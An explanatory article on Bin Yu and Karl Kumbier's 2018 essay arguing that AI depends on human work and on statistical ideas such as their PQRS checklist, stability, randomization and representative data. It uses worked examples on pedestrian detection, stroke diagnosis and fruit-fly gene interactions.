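# Bin Yu and Karl Kumbier's "Artificial intelligence and statistics" (2018)

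## What is the paper, and what does it argue?

*Artificial intelligence and statistics* is a four-page essay by Bin Yu and Karl Kumbier (2018), two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley. It concerns artificial intelligence (AI) in the form of computer systems that learn from data to do things like spot a pedestrian or read a brain scan. Yu and Kumbier argue that these systems depend on people to produce the data, design the algorithms and judge the results. They think statistics, the discipline of drawing conclusions from data, has some old and fairly simple ideas for organising that human work.

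"Artificial intelligence and statistics" appeared as a "Perspective" in *Frontiers of Information Technology & Electronic Engineering* in January 2018 (volume 19, issue 1, pages 6–9). It argues through examples and reports no new experiment. A preprint with the same title (Yu and Kumbier, 2017) is dated 12 December 2017. Yu held posts in statistics and computer science. Kumbier, then her doctoral student in the statistics department, later took a postdoctoral post in San Francisco.

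The essay appeared in a special issue on "artificial intelligence 2.0". Pan (2018), the journal's editor-in-chief, introduced the issue in *2018 special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0* by discussing the Chinese government's AI plan of July 2017, which aimed to make the country a global centre of AI innovation by 2030. One of the plan's research areas was "human-machine hybrid intelligence". Yu and Kumbier never mention the plan, but their phrase "human-machine collaboration" fits that area well.

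### The people behind the products

Their first example is the Amazon Echo, a smart speaker that answers spoken questions. The answers seem like magic, they write, until one notices that they barely go beyond quoting Wikipedia. People wrote those articles and recorded the music that the speaker plays, and Amazon's researchers designed and tested the algorithms that find both. The Associated Press reported in *AI's Dirty Little Secret* that workers around the world also transcribe snippets of speech that computers can't make out, and that this data helps Alexa, the Echo's voice assistant, work out what a user wants.

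The 2017 Echo is a dated example, since today's chatbots compose their answers instead of reading them out, but they depend on human writing at least as much. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton write that developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on massive amounts of human data and then fine-tune them with expert examples and human preferences. Silver and Sutton want AI to move beyond human data, so they have little reason to exaggerate the dependence.

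The second example is ImageNet, a database of photographs that researchers use to train computer vision systems. Yu and Kumbier put it at roughly 14 million labelled images in over 1000 categories. "Over 1000" is true but far too low, since ImageNet itself gives 14,197,122 images and 21,841 "synsets", or sets of words with the same meaning. Deng (2009) built the database with labels from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. According to a poster from ImageNet (2009), the researchers first collected images and then had the workers clean up the collection. Yu and Kumbier relied on this labour themselves, since they and a Berkeley neuroscience laboratory were using networks trained on ImageNet to describe how neurons in one part of the primate visual cortex respond.

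On self-driving cars, Yu and Kumbier cite a *Financial Times* article by Tim Bradshaw, who found that most companies in the field hire hundreds or thousands of people to label video so that algorithms can learn to recognise obstacles. According to a press passage quoted in Eschaton's *Robots Are Hard Work* (2017), such labellers often work in outsourcing centres in India or China and mark up thousands of hours of footage, frequently frame by frame. Schmidt writes in *Crowdsourced Production of AI Training Data* that the car industry's demand for such data has been high since 2017.

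Other statisticians had already noticed the human work behind AI. A 2016 post on the blog Simply Statistics, *How to create an AI startup*, described a service called GoButler that had its employees train a model and then replaced them with it. This example complicates Yu and Kumbier's argument because it makes the human contribution look temporary. They accept that the three products they discuss will need less manual input over time, but expect new applications to require it instead.

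### From human input to statistics

Yu and Kumbier worry about human input that nobody has organised. They point out that someone always applies a result to new people or situations, and that the answer can be wrong if the data came from the wrong context. In a self-driving car or a medical diagnosis, a wrong answer can kill. They ask, for instance, how weather, traffic and construction work affect the recognition of pedestrians. The prototype cars in the passage that Eschaton quotes drove around places such as Silicon Valley, Pittsburgh and Phoenix, and video from Phoenix won't be informative about snow, however carefully people label it. They also ask how a patient's age, gender and previous conditions affect an automated diagnosis, and they see a danger in results that doctors and patients can't understand and so can't check.

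Yu and Kumbier's remedy starts with a four-step checklist, PQRS, which stands for population, question of interest, representativeness of training data, and scrutiny of results. They add stability, the requirement that a result hold up under reasonable changes to the data or the model, and illustrate it with their own research on fruit-fly genes. They also draw on two principles from the design of experiments. Randomization means assigning treatments by chance, as in a drug trial. Local control means comparing like with like, for example by studying only patients who resemble the one being treated. They end by predicting that humans and statistics will "continue to play indispensable roles".

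The danger Yu and Kumbier describe is plausible, but they cite no actual crash or misdiagnosis. Friedrich, Antes and colleagues (2021), in *Is there a role for statistics in artificial intelligence?*, come closer to documenting it. They mention a fatal accident with an autonomous vehicle and give figures for a German police trial of facial recognition at a Berlin railway station. In the first phase, the system wrongly accepted 0.67% of faces on average, which means it mistakenly classified about one passer-by in 150 as a violent offender.

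The weaker half of the argument is the step from the premise that people are involved everywhere to the conclusion that statistics should organise their involvement. Safety engineers or software testers could start from the same premise and recommend their own discipline. Yu and Kumbier don't compare statistics with any of these alternatives. They use examples to show that its ideas fit the problems, which is about as much as they could do in four pages.

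### The statistical vocabulary

Most of the systems in the essay use **supervised learning**. Suppose doctors at a hospital have marked 1,000 brain scans from stroke patients "bleed" or "clot", according to the cause of the stroke. The scans are the inputs X and the marks are the labels Y. A learning program searches for a function g: X → Y, in Friedrich and colleagues' notation, that assigns a label to each scan. The hospital can then use g on a new scan that no doctor has marked.

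To find out how good g is, the hospital needs to test it on scans that weren't used to find it. It might use 800 scans as **training data** and hold back 200 as **test data**. Stanford's course notes *Trees, Validation, and Bias-Variance* compare testing on the training data to grading students on questions they have already seen. If g is right on 792 of the 800 training scans (99%) but only 150 of the 200 test scans (75%), the program has overfitted, meaning it has picked up quirks of the training scans that don't carry over to others. The 75% is the better estimate of how accurate g will be on new scans, at least for patients like those in the test set.

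That last condition matters because the 1,000 scans are only a **sample**. The **population** is the people or situations, and the conditions, that the data came from or that a conclusion is meant to cover. A conclusion can be wrong when the data came from one group and the conclusion is about another. The Apple Heart Study examined whether the Apple Watch can detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and had more than 400,000 participants. Friedrich and colleagues point out that the participants' average age was 41, while atrial fibrillation occurs almost exclusively in people over 65.

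Even samples from the right population differ from one another, which statisticians call **sampling variability**. If bleeds cause 20% of strokes, a random sample of 100 stroke patients may not contain exactly 20 bleeds. The standard deviation of the sample's share is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04, and about 95% of samples fall within two standard deviations, so anything from 12 to 28 bleeds would be unremarkable. With 10,000 patients, the range narrows to between 19.2% and 20.8%. More data reduces this kind of error, but it would not have fixed the problem with ages in the Apple study.

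A hospital usually has one sample and can't collect hundreds more to see how much they vary. The **bootstrap** draws new samples from the existing one instead. Each resample is the same size as the original, and the analyst puts every case back after drawing it, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. Suppose five patients are aged 52, 61, 67, 70 and 80, with a mean of 66. One resample might be 52, 61, 61, 70 and 80, with a mean of 64.8. Another might be 67, 67, 70, 80 and 80, with a mean of 72.8. The spread of the means across a thousand resamples is an estimate of how much the mean would vary from one real sample to another.

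A **decision tree** is a chain of yes-or-no questions that leads to a prediction. For example, a tree might check whether a patient is over 65, then whether their blood pressure is above 180, and predict a bleed if both are true. A single tree overfits easily, and a small change in the data can alter the first question and everything below it. A **random forest** combines several hundred trees. The program grows each tree on its own bootstrap resample of the data and considers only a random selection of the features when choosing each question. The forest's prediction is the majority vote of its trees, so it predicts a bleed if 340 out of 500 trees do.

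A **deep neural network** consists of many layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes on the sum, commonly replacing a negative sum with zero. For example, a unit with inputs of 0.5 and 0.2 and weights of 2 and −1 passes on 0.8. Training adjusts the weights, often millions of them, to make the last layer's output match the labels as closely as possible. A single weight means nothing to a doctor, which helps to explain why Yu and Kumbier call such networks "notoriously difficult to interpret".

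### Other statisticians on AI

Statisticians have since made similar arguments at greater length. Friedrich and thirteen colleagues argue that statistics can help with designing studies, assessing data quality, telling causes from associations, and measuring uncertainty. They complain that AI work often concentrates on analysing data and neglects the stages around it, starting with formulating a precise question. They also concede that machine learning researchers have long tested methods on many datasets, while statisticians tend to rely on theory and simulations, with one or two real examples.

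The American Statistical Association issued a statement on the subject in 2023. The boldest version came from the Royal Statistical Society in March 2026, in *AI is Statistics* (2026). The Society holds that large language models are complex statistical models, whereas Yu and Kumbier said only that AI is data-driven and calls for statistical concepts. The Society grants in a footnote that AI also draws on linear algebra, calculus, numerical optimisation and computer science. Everett (2026), the Society's head of policy, says in *Quarterly Policy Blog* that the purpose was "to make a provocative case", so the title should probably be read as a provocation.

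The Society's recommendations are more sober. One is very close to Yu and Kumbier's concern about context, and says that anyone who deploys AI where the stakes are high should check whether the data it is working on is similar to its training data. Flynn (2026), in *RWDS Big Questions*, returns to the old worry about magic, writing that people who see AI as magic will more easily believe that it is objective or infallible. By August the Society's task force had moved on to regulation in a second paper, which Flynn (2026), in *Royal Statistical Society AI task force says*, describes as an escalation of the first.

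All these authors are statisticians or work for statisticians, and they are recommending their own field. Neither Friedrich and colleagues nor the Society compare AI projects that followed statistical advice with projects that did without it. The Society also admits that the tools need more work before they suit modern models, partly because the public generally has no description of the training data.

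### The bitter lesson

Some AI researchers draw nearly the opposite lesson from the field's history. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) holds that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argues that researchers keep building their own knowledge into their systems, which helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from applying far more computing power to a general method, either search or learning. In chess, a program using massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later. In computer vision, neural networks replaced edge detectors and other hand-designed features.

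Sutton wrote a year after Yu and Kumbier and wasn't answering them, and the two essays disagree less than they seem to. Sutton objects to building human knowledge into the system, while Yu and Kumbier mostly want people to use their judgement in deciding what data to collect, what question to ask and whether to believe the result. Sutton even gives an example of statistics succeeding, a 1970s speech recognition competition in which statistical methods that did more computation beat methods that relied on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. The vision example also partly supports both sides, since networks trained on ImageNet learned from pictures that people had labelled. The main disagreement is over Yu and Kumbier's genetics work, where they chose decision trees partly because the trees mimic the way biological molecules act once they pass a threshold. This choice builds domain knowledge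 into the method, and Sutton would expect it to help only for a while.

Sutton later went further. He and Silver expect a new generation of AI agents to reach superhuman ability by learning mainly from their own experience. Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn this way "rather than from us", as Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* puts it. This position directly challenges the Echo, ImageNet and video-labelling examples, which all concern data that people made. It is a much weaker challenge to the other half of Yu and Kumbier's case, because an agent that gathers its own data in one setting can still fail in another, and someone has to find out whether it does before relying on it.

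## How does the PQRS checklist work?

Bin Yu coined PQRS while helping to create and teach Data 100, an undergraduate data science course at Berkeley. UC Berkeley lists her as one of four instructors for the first version, in spring 2017. According to the syllabus (UC Berkeley, 2017), she gave the third lecture, on formulating problems and designing experiments. The syllabus doesn't use the name PQRS, but the lecture's subject is close to what the checklist covers.

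### The four steps

Yu and Kumbier describe the **population** (P) as reflecting the conditions that produced the data. Identifying the population shows where chance affected the data, and therefore how uncertain the result is. It also helps prevent people from applying the result to people or places it doesn't cover.

The **question of interest** (Q) determines the quantity the analysis should calculate, which statisticians call the estimand. "How good is this pedestrian detector?" could mean how many pedestrians it misses or how often it mistakes a lamppost for one. A detector can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so an analyst who picks the wrong measure can calculate it correctly and still not answer the question.

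**Representativeness** (R) is the check on whether the training data contain relevant information on the population, given the question. The same check applies to test data, because a test can only reveal failures on the kinds of cases it includes. R overlaps a good deal with P, and Yu and Kumbier say that asking whether the population has changed deals with both.

**Scrutiny** (S) means evaluating the result in light of the other three steps, because a good overall figure can hide a serious failure. It includes exploring the data for surprises, testing specific suspicions, and asking whether the people concerned can interpret the result.

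### A pedestrian detector in the snow

Yu and Kumbier suggest using PQRS to find out how weather affects pedestrian recognition, but they don't work through the case. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians in clear weather and 20% in snow, and that 10% of the pedestrians in the test data are walking in snow. The average miss rate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%.

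The manufacturer now sells the car in a city where 40% of pedestrians are walking in snow:

0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 20% = 9.2%.

The detector is the same, but it misses more than twice as many people in the snowier city. Under P, the team has to describe that city, including its winters. Under Q, it decides that it wants the miss rate there, not the one on the test set. The team catches the problem under R, when it compares the test set's 10% snow with the city's 40%. Under S, it splits the test set's unremarkable 3.8% miss rate by weather and finds that the detector misses 2% of people without snow and 20% in snow. The 20% rate applies to anyone crossing the road in snow in either city.

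The 20% is uncertain. If the test data contain 1,000 pedestrians, only 100 are in snow, so the standard error of the snow figure is 4 percentage points. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 12% to 28%, which would put the city's average between 6.0% and 12.4%.

The calculation also assumes that snow in the new city is like snow in the test data. If snow there falls mostly at night, the 20% may be too low. If the test data contain no snow, there is nothing to reweight. Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, prove more generally that when two possible states of the world would produce identical data but have different answers, no amount of that kind of data can determine which answer is right. For example, snow-free test data from Phoenix could look the same whether a detector misses 5% or 50% of pedestrians in snow.

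Real detectors may have more trouble with darkness than with snow. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports that, for detectors trained in clear daytime conditions, performance on pedestrians typically fell by less than 15% in fog and snow, but by more in rain and at night. A team that considered only snow could therefore complete all four steps and still overlook the bigger danger.

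The usual accuracy measures also make Q harder to answer. A detector gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score, and the car reacts only to scores above some threshold. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that standard accuracy measures combine results across many thresholds, so they don't directly give the miss rate at the car's threshold. Real bad-weather data is also scarce, and one test set for fog has only 101 real images.

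### Diagnosing strokes from CT scans

For software that reads CT scans, P might be everyone who arrives at a particular hospital with a suspected stroke. Q could be whether the cause is a bleed or a clot, which matters because drugs that dissolve clots can make a bleed worse. Q could also be whether the patient has had a stroke at all. Data that suit one question may not suit the other.

A study described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Stroke Imaging in Emergency Settings* shows why R depends on the question. Researchers trained a neural network on 130 stroke patients and 130 patients with conditions that resembled strokes. The network recognised 80% of the strokes and correctly ruled out stroke in 86.2% of the other patients. With equal numbers in each group, about 85% of its stroke alarms would be right. If only 200 of every 1,000 suspected cases at a hospital were strokes,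 the network would flag 160 of them and about 110 of the other 800 patients, so only about 59% of its alarms would be right.

Hospitals differ in their equipment too. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan in the Interpretation of Non-Contrast Head CT in Acute Ischemic Stroke* notes that accuracy can vary with the scanner, the imaging protocol and the patients, and that most published models for detecting clot strokes on CT have been tested mainly on data from their own source. Many stroke centres already use such software routinely, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Digital Technologies Across the Stroke Continuum*. For S, a hospital could break down the errors by scanner, by the patient's age and by the time since the stroke began, and have its own doctors look at the scans the software got wrong.

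### Randomization and local control

PQRS includes little guidance on how to collect data, and the two principles from experimental design help with this. Randomization is for questions about what a treatment does. Suppose that 80% of patients with mild strokes and 40% of those with severe strokes recover, whether or not they take a new drug. Doctors give the drug to 80 mild and 20 severe cases, while 20 mild and 80 severe cases go without. Of the 100 treated patients, 72 recover, compared with 48 of the 100 untreated ones, so the drug looks very effective even though it does nothing.

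Severity is a confounder in this example because it affects both who gets the drug and who recovers. If doctors had assigned the drug by tossing a coin, each group would have contained about 50 mild and 50 severe cases, and about 60 patients would have recovered in each. Friedrich and colleagues list several ways to adjust for confounders afterwards, but an analyst can generally adjust only for confounders that are known and measured. A coin toss also balances the unmeasured ones, on average.

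Randomization supports the claim that the drug caused the recoveries in the trial, but P and R are still necessary because the participants may be unlike the hospital's patients. It would be useful to test AI tools in randomized trials too, because software can read scans accurately without improving anyone's treatment. *Artificial intelligence for MRI stroke detection*, a review of studies using a different kind of scan, found no randomized trials among them.

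In a designed experiment, local control typically means sorting the subjects into similar groups and randomizing within each group. Yu and Kumbier use the term more loosely, to mean analysing only the patients who resemble the one being treated. A 50-year-old with no other illnesses learns more from the recoveries of similar people than from an average that includes frail 90-year-olds.

Matching patients on more features makes the groups smaller. If half the patients in a group recover, the standard error of the recovery rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), where n is the number of patients. With 2,500 patients it is 1 percentage point, so the 95% range is roughly 48% to 52%. With 25 patients it is 10 points, and the range is 30% to 70%, which is too wide to be much use to a doctor. Matching on six yes-or-no features that each split the patients evenly would reduce a group of 2,500 to about 39, and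 a seventh would leave about 20. Yu and Kumbier acknowledge this problem and add that it's hard to know which features to match on, even with big data.

They don't offer a way around it, but statisticians have long had a partial one, which is to let small groups borrow information from the others. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, use it to estimate how well an AI system performs on types of task for which they have few graded examples. The estimate for a group is

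γ × (the group's own figure) + (1 − γ) × (the figure the other groups suggest), where γ = σ² / (σ² + d).

Here d is the squared standard error of the group's own figure, and σ² measures how much the groups really differ after allowing for their known characteristics. Suppose 50% of the group's 25 patients recovered, the other groups suggest 60%, and σ is 5 points. Then γ = 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.2, and the estimate is 58%. With 2,500 patients, γ would be 0.96 and the estimate would stay close to 50%. The weakness is that small groups depend most on the assumption that they resemble the others but have the least data to check it.

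### Data quality

Yu and Kumbier give representativeness its own letter but say almost nothing about whether the data are correct. In the snow example, suppose that 100 pedestrians cross the road and the detector misses 20. If the people labelling the video overlooked ten of those 20, the test data will contain 90 pedestrians and ten misses. The measured miss rate will be 11% instead of 20%, even if the video comes from the right city and shows the right amount of snow.

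Medical labels have a similar problem. In all the studies in the *Artificial intelligence for MRI stroke detection* review, the "correct" answer came from doctors' readings of the images or from the radiology report. A stroke is occasionally invisible on the scan, so software that always agreed with the radiologists could miss the same strokes they do.

In a section on data quality, Friedrich and colleagues point out that AI projects mainly use data collected for another purpose, such as medical billing. They also discuss missing values and measurement error. The reason a value is missing matters a great deal. If nurses skip the blood pressure reading when a patient is too ill, an analyst who drops the incomplete records will end up with a sample that is healthier than the hospital's patients.

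Scrutiny could catch some of these errors, since it includes exploring the data, and a four-page paper has little room to discuss them. According to UC Berkeley, Yu's colleague Joseph Hellerstein was due to lecture in her course on preparing data and the errors commonly found in it, two days after her own lecture on problem formulation. Even so, a reader who had only the checklist could complete all four items without checking the data's labels.

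The checklist is right to emphasize representativeness (R), because a large dataset can still be unrepresentative. Friedrich and colleagues illustrate this with the Apple Heart Study, whose 400,000 participants were mostly too young. Size could still help, though. If even 5% of the participants were over 65, an analyst could study those 20,000 people separately. The main remaining concern would be whether older people who wear an Apple Watch resemble those who don't.

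Nolan and Pérez (2018), in *Principles & Techniques of Data Science*, asked Data 100 students how large a database must be to beat a random sample of 100 people, if people with the trait of interest are slightly more likely to be in the database. Suppose half of a population of 10 million has the trait, and the database includes 60% of those people and 40% of everyone else. Of its 5 million records, 60% are for people with the trait, which is 10 points too high. The random sample has a standard error of 5 points, so its estimate will be closer to the truth about 95% of the time.

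Nolan and Pérez conclude in their slides that the 100 people can be more accurate than even a database covering 90% of the population. But that requires a fairly strong bias, not the "slight" one they mention. If half the population has the trait, the database would have to include about 99% of people with it and 81% of people without it for its error to reach 5 points.

Kawano and colleagues found the same kind of error in chatbot data. They took conversations in which users had rated every response, so the true average was known. They then drew samples in which rejected responses were about twice as likely to appear. Larger samples didn't remove the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true average much less than 95% of the time. They cite the statistician Xiao-Li Meng's warning that more data makes people more confident in their wrong conclusions.

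### Representative in what sense?

The checklist relies heavily on the word "representative", which has no fixed meaning. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the word from the 1890s to the present. Some people use it to mean typical. Others use it for a sample with the same proportions as the population, or for a dataset with enough cases from every group. The statistician Jerzy Neyman applied it to the sampling method rather than the sample, so a representative method could produce a lopsided sample.

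These meanings can lead to different datasets. In a city where 1% of pedestrians walk in snow, a miniature of the city with 1,000 pedestrians would include ten in snow, far too few to measure the miss rate there. A dataset with 500 pedestrians in snow and 500 in clear weather would measure both miss rates well, but its overall miss rate would be badly wrong for the city unless the team reweighted it. Which dataset is more representative depends on what the team wants to know.

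Yu and Kumbier's definition handles this fairly well. They ask for relevant information relative to the question, which is closer to coverage than to a miniature and ties R to Q. But the definition leaves open how much information is enough and which features to check. Weather is an obvious feature, but umbrellas, wheelchairs and Halloween costumes might matter too, and no dataset can match a city on everything. Chasalow and Levy conclude that "representative" can "rarely stand alone", so a team using PQRS should say what its data represent and in which respects.

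The answer also goes out of date. Chasalow and Levy quote the statistician David Hand, who suspects that the usual assumption that future cases will resemble the ones a system learned from is "perhaps more often incorrect than correct". A team would have to repeat the checklist after the system goes into use.

### Models without a single population

The pedestrian detector has one task, but people use the same language model to draft contracts, fix software and ask about a rash, so P and Q have no single answer. Outsiders usually can't see the training data either, which makes it hard for them to judge whether the data are representative. Researchers working on evaluation in 2025 and 2026 have mostly tried to work out what the test questions represent instead.

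Many tests do badly by this standard. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that developers use to compare language models. It treats the tasks in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling, and 12.3% relied entirely on data that happened to be available. In one of the paper's examples, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model does with larger numbers.

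Even a careful sampler has to choose what to estimate. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on one fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on all the questions that could have been in the set.

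Suppose a model always gets the same 70 questions out of 100 right. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70%, with no uncertainty. If the 100 questions are a random sample from a very large pool, the standard error of its estimated accuracy on the whole pool is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. A second model that always gets 73 right is definitely better on the benchmark, but may not be better on the pool. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the work, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

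The larger pool still consists of questions like those in the benchmark, which may be nothing like the ones people ask. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, warns that more questions and better estimates reduce the error on material like the benchmark's but give no information about performance in real use. A varied set of questions doesn't guarantee good coverage either. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) examined SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions from OpenAI, and found that about 117 of them (2.70%) came from one rater's preoccupation with the founding dates of places in Colombia. These questions made the benchmark's coverage of poorer countries look better than it was.

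Kawano and colleagues instead define the population by how a system is used. It might be all the customer-support conversations that a company's system handled in a given period, with a separate average for each type of conversation. The company would grade a random sample of them, not just the ones that customers complained about. PQRS can handle a population defined this way. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) is another example. It considers tests divided into several conditions, with weights that come from outside the test, much as the 40% for snow came from the city's weather.

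*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) asks authors to state the intended population and the decision a score should inform before treating a difference in scores as a difference in ability. These two requirements are close to P and Q. In August, NIST (2026) announced a testing framework that evaluators can adapt to particular applications, including language models.

PQRS can therefore still work for a general-purpose model, but someone has to go through it for each use. That will often be the organisation deploying the model, since the developer can't foresee every use. This is much more work than checking a detector once. The check also comes late, because a company can't sample real conversations until customers have started relying on the answers.

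## What is the stability principle, and does it make AI interpretable?

Scrutiny, the last step of PQRS, requires someone to understand a result well enough to criticise it. Yu and Kumbier distinguish two kinds of interpretability. Algorithmic interpretability concerns how an algorithm turns inputs into outputs, such as which parts of a brain scan lead it to classify the scan as a bleed. Domain interpretability concerns what a result means in its field, such as what a bleed in that part of the brain implies for treatment. Both depend on the reader, because an explanation that helps a radiologist may mean nothing to a patient.

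Yu and Kumbier think interpretability is "becoming a necessity", in medicine and more broadly. Sosa and Betancourt think the need for an explanation depends on the question and on how serious a mistake would be. In their view, a prediction can be well supported even when nobody can follow how the system reached it. They accept that an explanation may be essential in high-stakes cases, where people have to spot errors or challenge a decision.

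### The right to an explanation

Yu and Kumbier also appeal to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016. They write that it gives users a "right" to explanations of algorithms and their results, but this was debatable. Among the passages of the regulation quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), only recital 71, which is part of the preamble, mentions an explanation of the decision. Article 22 lists safeguards that include the right to contest a decision but not a right to have it explained. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

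The Court of Justice of the European Union has since read Article 15 generously. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision, and sending her the algorithm would not be enough. It could be appropriate to tell her how much the result would have changed with different personal data, which amounts to a small stability test on her case.

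Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, writes that the Court "arguably confirmed" the right, and asks how far people can enforce it. The right covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. According to Reed Smith's *IT Data Protection Update Germany* (2026), a court in Stuttgart held that producing a credit score is not in itself such a decision. Yu and Kumbier were broadly right that EU law provides for explanations, but they went too far in concluding that diagnostic software must be explainable to doctors and patients. If a doctor considers the software's answer and then makes the diagnosis, this particular right may not apply.

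### What stability means

Yu and Kumbier propose making algorithms easier to interpret through the stability principle, which Yu had set out earlier in *Stability* (2013). A conclusion is stable if it is robust to "appropriate perturbations" of the data or the model. Stability means little until an analyst specifies a target (the result that should hold up), a perturbation, and a measure of how much the target changes. A model can give stable predictions even if its list of important features is unstable.

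Yu's example of an appropriate perturbation comes from brain imaging. Researchers might record brain activity for two hours, but they could just as easily have stopped ten minutes earlier or later. A scientific conclusion shouldn't depend on those ten minutes, so it should still hold when a small part of the data is removed.

Yu and the Gallant neuroscience laboratory at Berkeley wanted to know which features of a film drive activity in each small cube of the visual cortex. They had 7,200 observations and 8,556 candidate features, such as an edge at a particular angle and place on the screen. They used the Lasso, a form of regression that gives most features a weight of zero. Analysts usually choose how strongly to push weights towards zero by finding the setting that predicts best on held-out data. When features are correlated, as they are in films, the set selected this way tends to change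 from one resample of the data to the next.

Yu and a colleague, Chinghway Lim, added a measure of stability. They left out one block of data at a time, refitted the model, and calculated

ES = (average squared distance of the refits' predictions from their mean) / (squared size of that mean).

Suppose three refits predict a brain signal of 9, 10 and 11 at some moment in the film. The average squared distance from the mean is 0.67, and dividing by the squared mean, 10², gives an ES of 0.0067. If they had predicted 5, 10 and 15, the ES would have been 0.167, or 25 times as high. Lim and Yu chose the setting with the lowest ES among those that allowed a model no larger than the usual method would.

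Across 2,088 of these cubes, the average number of features fell by about 60%, from 58.8 to 24.3. The average correlation between predicted and actual brain signals fell only from 0.506 to 0.499, which Yu gives as a 1.3% loss. More than half of the features therefore added almost nothing to prediction, and a neuroscientist who tried to interpret them all would have wasted a lot of effort.

This doesn't show that the remaining 24 features are the right ones, because ES measures whether the predictions are stable, not whether the same features keep appearing. Simulations provide better evidence because the true features are known. Yu reports that in simulations the method picked far fewer false features but missed somewhat more true ones.

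### Two tests for a stroke scan

Yu and Kumbier suggest two perturbations for software that diagnoses strokes from CT scans, though they don't carry them out. The first is to retrain the algorithm on different subsamples of the training scans. A hospital with 1,000 scans could train 100 versions, each on a random 800, and run them all on the same new patient's scan. If 97 versions output "bleed", the diagnosis hardly depends on which patients were in the training data, whereas a split of 58 "bleed" and 42 "clot" would mean it depends on them a great deal.

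The second is to add a little noise to the scan and see whether the diagnosis changes. This tests whether the software relies on details with no medical meaning. The noise has to be realistic, perhaps about as strong as the difference between two scans of the same patient on the same machine. If it were strong enough to hide a small bleed, a change in the diagnosis would be correct.

Yu and Kumbier let users and doctors decide how much instability is tolerable. They describe instability as one measure of uncertainty to consider when telling a patient the diagnosis. A doctor might tell the second patient that the software's answer is unreliable and order another test before giving a clot-dissolving drug.

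The doctor shouldn't say there is a 58% chance of a bleed. The 58 is a count of versions of the software, and they could all share a fault. To turn it into a probability, the hospital would have to check how many earlier patients with similar counts had bleeds. The versions also agree more than they would if each had come from a different hospital, because any two random sets of 800 scans from the same 1,000 have about 640 in common. If some patients have several scans, the hospital should leave out whole patients, not single scans. Otherwise, nearly identical images will make the software look more stable than it is.

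### How iterative random forests work

The essay's main example of stability in use is iterative random forests (iRF), an algorithm that Basu, Kumbier, Yu and colleagues introduced in *iterative Random Forests to discover predictive and stable high-order interactions* (2017). They wanted to know which proteins act together to switch on genes in fruit-fly embryos. Each case was a stretch of DNA, labeled active if it could switch on a gene in the early embryo. The features were measurements of how strongly various proteins bind to the DNA and of chemical marks on the material that packages it.

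The algorithm starts with an ordinary random forest, in which every feature is equally likely to be considered for each question in a tree. It then scores each feature by how well questions about it separated active from inactive sequences, and grows a new forest in which higher-scoring features are considered more often. In the fruit-fly study it grew five forests this way. The algorithm never excludes a feature completely, so one that matters only in combination with others can still appear.

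Next, iRF searches the last forest for features that appear on the same decision paths. Each sequence follows a path of questions down each tree, and the algorithm records which features are on it. It then picks paths of active sequences at random and keeps only the features they share. If one path used the fruit-fly proteins Zelda, Giant, Twist and Krüppel, another used Zelda, Giant and Twist, and a third used those three and Hunchback, iRF would keep Zelda, Giant and Twist. Repeating this many times finds recurring combinations without checking every possible one.

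Finally, the algorithm draws bootstrap samples of the data, 30 in this study, then refits the last forest and repeats the search on each. A combination's stability score is the share of samples in which the search finds it, so one found in 28 of the 30 scores 0.93. These scores may be somewhat too high because iRF takes the last forest's feature weights from the full dataset and reuses them for every bootstrap sample. The scores therefore don't reflect how much the weights would have varied from sample to sample.

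Stability is only part of what makes the results interpretable here. A decision tree already consists of questions that a biologist can read, and the stability score helps to decide which of the many paths to take seriously. The score couldn't make sense of an algorithm that offered nothing readable.

### The fruit-fly results

Basu and colleagues had 7,809 DNA sequences, of which about 10% were active. They trained the forests on 3,912 and tested them on the rest. They measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a forest finds most of the active sequences without flagging many inactive ones. All five forests scored 0.5, compared with about 0.1 for random guessing.

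The interpretation changed much more than the accuracy. The first forest produced no three-way interactions with a stability score above 0.5, and the fifth produced nine. Accuracy alone gave no reason to prefer the fifth forest. But reweighting is bound to make some combinations more stable, because it keeps steering the trees towards the same features. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that only experiments can show which interactions are real.

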